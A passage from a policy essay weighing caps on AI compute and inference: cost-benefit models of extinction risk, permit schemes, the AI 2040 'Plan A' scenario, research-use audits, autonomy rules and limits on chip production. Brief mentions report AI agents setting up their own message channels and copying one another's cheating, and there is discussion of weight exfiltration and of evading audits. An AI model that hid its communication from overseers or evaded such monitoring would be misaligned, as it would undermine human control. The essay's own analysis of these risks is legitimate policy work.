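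In Jones's main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in about ten years. Half of that risk is removable, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year on reducing the risk. Jones ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero. Spending isn't worthwhile if the risk is very small or if money does little to reduce it. When Jones lowers the risk in the main example from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the best level of spending falls to zero.

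These results don't depend on counting the welfare of future generations. Shulman and Thornley similarly conclude in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies governments in spending much more to prevent catastrophes. In Jones's main example, giving modest weight to future people nearly doubles the best level of spending, to 29.5 percent.

The same method gives a break-even point for a cap. If a cap costs 1 percent of US GDP for one year, that is about $900 a person:

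> $900 ÷ $10,000,000 = 0.00009, or 0.009 percentage points

The cap would break even if it lowered each American's risk of death by 9 in 100,000, equivalent to saving about 31,000 lives. The table gives the break-even point for other costs.

| Cost of the cap | Cost per person | Break-even reduction in the risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent of GDP for one year | $450 | 0.0045 percentage points |
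| 1 percent for one year | $900 | 0.009 |
| 1 percent a year for five years | $4,500 | 0.045 |
| 5 percent a year for five years | $22,500 | 0.225 |

These reductions are small compared with many estimates of the risk. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. To be worthwhile, a cap that cost 1 percent of GDP would need to remove only about 1/550 of a 5 percent risk, but nine-tenths of a 0.01 percent risk.

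But the calculation does not establish whether a cap would reduce the risk at all, which is what people disagree about. Suppose each extra year before AI reaches critical capabilities lowers the risk by half a percentage point. A cap that delayed those capabilities by six months would then lower it by 0.25 points, about 28 times the break-even amount for a cost of 1 percent. If developers moved enough chips from customers to research, the same cap might cause no delay in its first year, and users would bear the cost without any reduction in risk.

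A limit on inference could increase the risk by freeing chips for frontier research or by making software flaws more expensive to fix. Because the break-even point is so low, a small increase in risk matters as much as a small decrease. A cap that raised the risk by 0.009 points would do as much harm as losing 1 percent of GDP, in addition to the GDP lost through the cap itself.

Only the added benefit of limiting inference counts toward the break-even point. If a training cap alone could reduce risk as much, the $900 would be wasted however large the danger was.

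### Delayed cures

Lost GDP leaves out the people who would die while waiting for a treatment. About 3 million Americans die each year. If AI eventually led to medicine that lowered that number by 1 percent, each year of delay would cost about 30,000 lives. That is 0.009 percent of the population, so the delay would do as much harm as losing 1 percent of GDP. If the new medicine lowered deaths by 10 percent, a cap that delayed it by a year would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by an additional 0.09 points to break even. (This values every life equally. Most people who die of disease are old, and counting years of life instead would give a smaller loss.)

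Limiting inference for a year could delay a cure by less than a year. Even if AI agents found a promising drug in a week instead of a year, researchers would still have to test it on animals and then on patients, and wait to see who recovers. More agents can't shorten that wait much. A cap would cause longer delays in fields where most of the work is computation, such as mathematics or the design of new proteins. If the cap made inference ten times as expensive, a drug company that expected a profitable medicine could still pay for it, but a university group studying a rare disease might have to stop.

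Nobody seems to have measured how many months a given cap would delay medical progress, so both sides have to guess. Jones's earlier work, from 2024, shows why the guess matters. He asked how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI that raised economic growth to 10 percent a year. Richer people gain less from each extra dollar and have more to lose by dying, which limits the risk that growth alone can justify. But Jones found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also lowers death rates, because people are then weighing one chance of dying against another, and becoming richer no longer makes them more cautious.

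That result assumes a choice between deploying AI and giving up its benefits. The essay *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* extends the model so that society can pause deployment to work on safety and the economy can grow without AI. Growth without AI weakens the case for accepting a high risk, because people still get richer if they reject AI or wait for it.

### Are the gains delayed or lost?

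Supporters of a cap can argue that most of the losses it causes are temporary, while extinction would be permanent. The knowledge of how to build chips and models doesn't disappear during a freeze. A company that builds a data center three years later can fill it with better chips and run more efficient models on them. In his review of earlier research, Jones describes a result by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman that it can be best to delay adopting a technology that could do irreversible harm.

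Opponents can reply that a delay harms anyone who needed the service in the meantime. A student who had no tutor in 2027 doesn't get that school year back when tutoring becomes cheap in 2030, and a patient who dies in 2028 gains nothing from a cure in 2029.

Even a delay that ends with a full recovery can be expensive. Suppose AI would add 3 percentage points to yearly growth for ten years, and a freeze delays all of that extra growth by two years. By the end of the second year, output is almost 6 percent lower than it would have been. It stays that far behind for eight more years and catches up only in the twelfth. The lost output adds up to more than half of one year's GDP. A freeze that left existing chips running would delay only part of the extra growth, so it would cost less.

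Some of the lost gains might never be recovered. The owners of existing data centers would profit from the shortage and have a reason to lobby to keep it. Engineers and chip companies might move to countries without a freeze. A longer wait could also be dangerous if the world is in a risky period that growth would help it leave. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who suggest that society might be safer in such a period if it grew faster, because it would sooner be rich enough to spend heavily on safety.

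That argument depends on where the risk comes from. If each year brings some danger whatever people do, getting through the period quickly helps. But if the danger comes from particular steps, such as training a model that nobody can control, reaching those steps sooner leaves less time to prepare. Even then, delaying the services that existing models provide helps only if it also delays those steps or leaves people better prepared for them.

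## Could a limit reach the dangerous uses and spare the rest?

A freeze on data centers makes computing power scarcer for both a school's tutoring program and a developer's research agents, because they run on the same chips. Other limits are meant to restrict only some uses. Each can be judged by which safety benefits of a freeze it keeps, which drawbacks it avoids and how people could get around it.

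| Design | Benefit it keeps | Cost it avoids | Main leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute cap with tradable permits | Fewer agents and, in time, slower research | Chips stuck in low-value uses | Developers outbid other users, and software gets more from each chip |
| Training cap | Smaller training runs | Nearly all the cost to users | Experiments, research agents and better algorithms |
| Limit on a developer's own research use | Slower research | Higher prices for customers | Research that looks like customer service or safety work |
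| Rules on autonomy or copies | Fewer unsupervised or coordinated agents | Restrictions on chat and supervised work | Careless approvals, and models that people run privately |

### Tradable permits

Under a permit scheme, a government decides how much AI computing power may exist, issues permits for that amount and lets owners trade them. Chips then go to whoever can earn the most from them, so the cap reduces economic output as little as possible. In the earlier example of a cap that doubled the price of AI output, users paid an extra $100 million to the owners of existing chips. If the government auctioned the permits every year, it could collect most of that money instead.

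Permits don't steer chips toward safe uses. A frontier developer can outbid a hospital for a permit as easily as for a chip, so a government that wanted to protect the hospital would have to reserve permits for it.

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) favor market-based limits as a way to encourage efficiency, not as a safety measure. They argue that developers rely on larger models and more chips when they could be improving efficiency, which shuts out academics and smaller companies and uses more energy. A permit market would reward efficiency. For a safety cap, that reward is partly a drawback, because a more efficient company can run more agents per permit. If software tripled the number of agents per chip each year, the government would have to withdraw two-thirds of the permits each year to keep the number of agents constant.

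A tax could replace the cap. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose token taxes, which are surcharges on model output at the point of sale. A sales tax suits their aim of protecting tax revenue and living standards from automation, but it would be a poor way to slow frontier models. Suppose a unit of output costs $1 to produce and the tax adds another $1. Customers would pay $2, but output from the developer's own research agents would still cost $1 because it isn't sold. Customers would buy less, and the developer could move the spare chips to research.

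### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, includes a permit scheme in a much larger plan, which it recommends through a year-by-year scenario. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which arrives in 2040 rather than 2030 as a result. The authors give something like this plan a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo.

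The part of the plan that concerns computing power works roughly as follows:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, gives the estimated share they could find as 98.5 percent.
2. All these chips go to data centers that both sides can audit.
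3. Both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same pace, then pause in the mid-2030s when AI matches top human experts.
4. AI-run industry may operate only in monitored special economic zones. The production of robots and computing power may grow no more than fourfold a year, and companies need permits for both.

A review of the scenario, *Plan A by AI 2040*, quotes its figures for 2032, when the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. Demand is so strong that a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. Money from the scheme pays for a citizens' dividend, since only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037.

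A fourfold limit wouldn't restrict anyone at the current pace, because the computing power of newly sold chips has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. It matters in the scenario because AI and robots have learned to build factories. The 5 billion H100-equivalents would be about 250 times what manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. At the rates implied by Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.6, that much computing power could run roughly 9 billion agents with very long contexts, or more than 100 billion with moderate ones, even without better software.

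The plan therefore accepts enormous growth in inference. It would slow frontier models with the capability ceiling and by holding back better algorithms, so that most progress comes from more computing power. Astral Codex Ten explains that if algorithms improved until a university's hardware could train a dangerous model, neither country could check whether the other was cheating.

The main reason to cap growth is to preserve the balance of power. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent. If the two started at the same size, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years, and China might start a new arms race long before then. Rodriguez and Cox describe the scheme as limiting growth to one doubling a year, which is compatible with the fourfold limit if economic output grows more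 slowly than the stock of machines.

The authors still expect unprecedented growth. In their scenario, American output rises by a little over 80 percent a year from 2033 to 2039. The world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, according to a footnote quoted in a reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement, which works out to 70 percent a year. The review's author thinks these numbers are high and guesses 30 to 60 percent a year under the weaker restrictions that governments are more likely to adopt.

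### Objections to Plan A

One objection is that so much computing power would make a failed deal more dangerous. The review quotes Tom Davidson, who compares the extra chips to dry tinder. A shortage of computing power might otherwise have prevented AI from rapidly improving itself. After years of growth under the plan, that shortage would be gone, so if the deal collapsed, the race could be much faster than if nobody had signed it. The review responds that people would also know more about alignment by then, which would reduce the risk.

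Kokotajlo's more drastic answer is for countries to destroy the data centers built after the deal if it breaks down, which would return everyone to roughly where they started. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that this gives the United States and China an easy way to cripple each other's economies, even for reasons unrelated to AI. If China came to depend less on AI chips than the United States did, it might gain by destroying both sides' data centers.

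Most people in the scenario live on a citizens' dividend that depends on computing power. In Astral Codex Ten's account, it rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. A government that destroyed its data centers would also destroy its citizens' income, so its promise to do so might not be believable. Voters would also have a strong reason to want a higher cap. A plan that lets inference grow this much needs some other way to keep a shutdown possible.

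The level of the cap would cause disputes too. The review predicts that China would resist a limit per person, because that would reduce its lead in robots, while the United States would resist a limit based on the number each country already has. The review suggests leaving robots out of the main agreement and adding them a year or two later.

Other critics doubt that governments can hold back algorithms. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant expects researchers to discover and publish a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that such sudden leaps seem to have been rare. Another participant imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a small improvement, which several competitors copy during the months American regulators take to work out whether it matters.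 This critic thinks rules on algorithms could slow progress by a factor of two at most, and has more faith in governments' ability to control physical objects such as chips and factories.

That criticism leads to a variant that some participants call Plan A*. Governments would let algorithms improve but severely restrict the supply of computing power, which its proponent thinks would often be enough alone for a delay of 15 to 30 years. Inference would be scarce under this variant, whereas the original plan would keep it abundant. The choice between them depends on the elasticity discussed earlier. If research agents can largely replace experiments, algorithms could keep improving quickly on scarce chips, and the original plan's direct control of algorithms becomes more important. If they can't, the variant achieves a similar delay with a rule that is easier to check, but users lose far more.

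### A training cap alone

People who worry only about new models can leave inference almost entirely unrestricted. One participant in the same discussion wants to ban AI research and close the leading companies, but would let the public keep using already widespread models, because those models probably couldn't cause a loss of human control. Users would give up little in the short run. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's view that AI frozen at today's capabilities would still transform society over 20 years about as much as the internet did.

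Such a cap wouldn't reduce fraud, accidents or dependence on AI. It would also weaken over time unless governments tightened it. If algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate they have been, a run at the limit two years from now would achieve what takes 12 times as much computing power today. To prevent that, governments would have to cut the limit to a twelfth of its original level. Algorithms might improve more slowly if researchers had no large training runs to learn from, but AI agents could still use inference to do the research.

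### Limits on a developer's own use

A limit on research use tries to stop those agents without touching customers. Dean and Larsen illustrate what it could do to the division of a company's chips:

| Use | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
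| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customers would get about 2.7 times as much inference from the same company. Under a data center freeze, the company would probably do the reverse. Prices would fall and defenders could scan more software, but scammers could also run more agents, and businesses could automate more jobs.

Kokotajlo welcomes that direction. He thinks the world would be much better off if AI companies automated other people's jobs first and their own last, and he suggests that 80 percent of a company's computing power should serve customers. Someone who fears dependence on AI more than a sudden leap in its abilities would prefer the reverse. Dean and Larsen don't expect the limit to be enough by itself. They want governments to use the year or so it might give them to set up something more durable, such as Plan A.

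In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. This is a much narrower limit of the same kind, and customers lose nothing by it. If Anthropic finished a new frontier model every three months, its researchers would be unable to use the newest one for this work about 15 percent of the time. If the wait were 60 to 90 days, as Amodei suggests for a law, they would be unable to use it for between two-thirds and nearly all of the time.

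A wait may also be easier to verify than a limit on research's share of computing power. Dean and Larsen suggest that the records they propose could be used to verify both. The records would name the model behind each internal job and list any research jobs it launched, so an auditor could search the records from the first 14 days for the new model's name. But the company would also need to test the model during that time, and the auditor would have to distinguish those tests from research.

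### Why uses are hard to tell apart

Suppose someone asks a coding agent why a training program runs slowly on 1,000 chips. The request might come from a university, a bank building a fraud detector or the AI developer's own research team. The chips running the agent perform the same calculations in each case, and the text could be identical. To classify the request, an auditor needs to know who sent it and how the answer was used.

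Customer service can also turn into research afterwards. Dean and Larsen would count 2 of the 19 percentage points for customer service in their example as research, because the company later uses the resulting data for training. But the company may decide to train on a conversation months later, when the report for that period has already come out.

Auditors couldn't read every conversation, because some customers have agreements under which the developer keeps no copy. The proposed records would still show how many tokens those customers used and on which model. But a company that wanted to disguise research could route the work through an outside firm with such an agreement. Using computing power outside the company is one of the evasions that most worry Dean and Larsen.

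Safety research is also hard to separate from capabilities research. A better method for catching a model's mistakes makes the model safer, but developers can also use the method to grade training attempts and build a stronger model. Dean and Larsen would restrict any work with capability benefits. That closes an obvious loophole, but it makes some safety research compete with ordinary research for a small allowance.

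An audit could still catch a lot of cheating. Dean and Larsen suggest reports every two weeks or so, each describing perhaps 30 projects that the company has classified as something other than capabilities research. The auditor would choose them at random, with larger projects more likely to appear. If a tenth of that computing power were really going to capabilities research, the chance of drawing at least one disguised project would be:

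> 1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96 percent

If 2 percent were disguised, a single report would have a 45 percent chance of including an example, and ten reports would almost certainly include at least one. The auditor would still have to recognize it from the company's description.

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic method would withstand a company determined to cheat, but they argue that additional measures could keep the error around 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's computing power, a company limited to 15 percent for capabilities research could use 21 percent, or 40 percent more than the rule allowed. That is still about a third of the 64 percent in their example.

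Kokotajlo wants research to be almost completely public and conversations with customers to stay private. This would be much easier if the two ran in different data centers. An auditor could then inspect everything in the research data centers and check only that the others ran finished models. However, the developer could no longer run experiments in the data centers that serve customers when demand is low.

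### Rules on autonomy and copies

Governments could also regulate how agents work, whoever runs them. They could limit how long an agent may act before a person approves its next steps, how many copies of a model one owner may run, or how many agents may communicate. These rules would barely affect a student using a chatbot or a programmer closely watching one agent.

An approval rule ties the number of unsupervised agents to the amount of human attention. If a million agents ran around the clock and each needed approval every four hours, people would have to make 6 million decisions a day. A reviewer who carefully handled 50 a day could cover about eight agents, so the company would need 120,000 reviewers. It could get around the rule by having each reviewer approve thousands of requests without reading them.

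Such a rule might be only a small burden now, since OpenAI's agents still often need human help with longer tasks. As agents needed less help, the burden would grow, and people would be more tempted to approve everything.

Limits on copies are easy to evade if they count only running sessions, because one fast agent can do the work of 50 slow ones, as in the AI 2027 forecast. *Keep the Future Human* would limit the speed of each AI system, but an owner could respond by running more systems. The two limits therefore have to be used together, and a limit on each owner's total output would cover both speed and the number of copies.

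Rules on communication between agents could keep much of the benefit of running fewer agents, with far fewer drawbacks, as in the earlier example of copied cheating. But OpenAI's agents found their own way to exchange messages before the Hugging Face intrusion, so companies would need technical barriers as well as instructions.

Criminals wouldn't follow any of these rules. Anyone with suitable chips can download an open model and run as many unregistered copies as the hardware allows. Data center controls can restrict those copies only if the chips are in a supervised data center. Plan A relies on such controls, allowing billions of expert-level agents but keeping them in guarded data centers with network connections so slow that, according to Astral Codex Ten, an agent would need decades to copy out a model's weights.

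### Moving inference abroad

A limit in one country may move inference to another. Suppose chip factories would make 10 million H100-equivalents in a year, 6 million of them for a country that then freezes data center construction. If foreign data centers buy 3 million of those and the factories never make the other 3 million, the world's supply still grows by 7 million. The freeze then removes 30 percent of the year's growth, instead of the 60 percent it would have removed if foreign data centers had bought none of the 6 million.

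Inference is especially easy to relocate because only text or images have to cross the border. A company in a country that froze capacity could send its requests to agents abroad and barely notice the difference. Criminals could do the same, and foreign agents could copy one another's faults as easily as domestic ones. The Sanders bill would block chip exports to countries without similar laws, but American law can't stop China from making its own chips.

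Leakage might undo less of a limit's effect on research. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress. If he is right, slowing American research would slow both countries. China's reliance on American progress wouldn't help limit the number of agents, however, and American developers could still weaken the effect on research by renting data centers abroad.

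### Limiting chip production

Because chips can be moved, David Krueger and others propose controlling their production. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and a few factories make them, so a government would have far fewer sites to watch than if it monitored the world's data centers. Astral Codex Ten lists Nvidia and Huawei among the designers, and TSMC, Intel and SMIC as manufacturers.

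A halt to chip production would take a long time to reduce inference. One participant in the discussion of Plan A thinks most AI chips fail after about five years of use. The table assumes that every chip lasts exactly five years, that the stock had been growing 2.6-fold a year before the halt, and that software triples the output of each chip every year.

| Years after production stops | Chips still working | Agents of today's ability, compared with the start |
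|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 3 times as many |
| 2 | 95% | 9 times |
| 3 | 86% | 23 times |
| 4 | 62% | 50 times |
| 5 | 0% | none |

Few chips fail at first because most of them are new when production stops. In reality, failures would be more spread out and owners would keep old chips running longer, so capacity would decline over several years. But society could still become deeply dependent on AI and then lose it.

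Krueger and his co-authors propose replacing current chips with inference-only ones that run approved models. Rodriguez and Cox mention a related idea from Kokotajlo, who wants engineers to build kits that convert existing chips. These designs separate uses in the hardware, and they could stop reinforcement learning research, which auditors might mistake for customer service. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights after every training step, so a chip that accepted only approved weights couldn't produce the next round of attempts. Research agents based on an approved model would still run, unless the rule also covered what people asked them to do.

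A more extreme proposal in the Plan A discussion is to destroy chip factories, their equipment and many existing chips. Its proponent estimates that rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years, so a broken agreement wouldn't lead straight back to a race. Another participant warns that a secret project with 100,000 chips would then matter more. It would be tiny compared with Plan A's legal data centers, but it might give its owner a real advantage in a world that had given up advanced computing.

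Ordinary computers are another possible way around a limit. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* considers a government that secretly trains a dangerous model on consumer hardware. That could take 5 to 10 percent of the world's computers, too many to use unnoticed. If production of consumer hardware were on track to roughly double, Plan A suggests considering permits for those chips too, or redesigning them so that they couldn't train AI.
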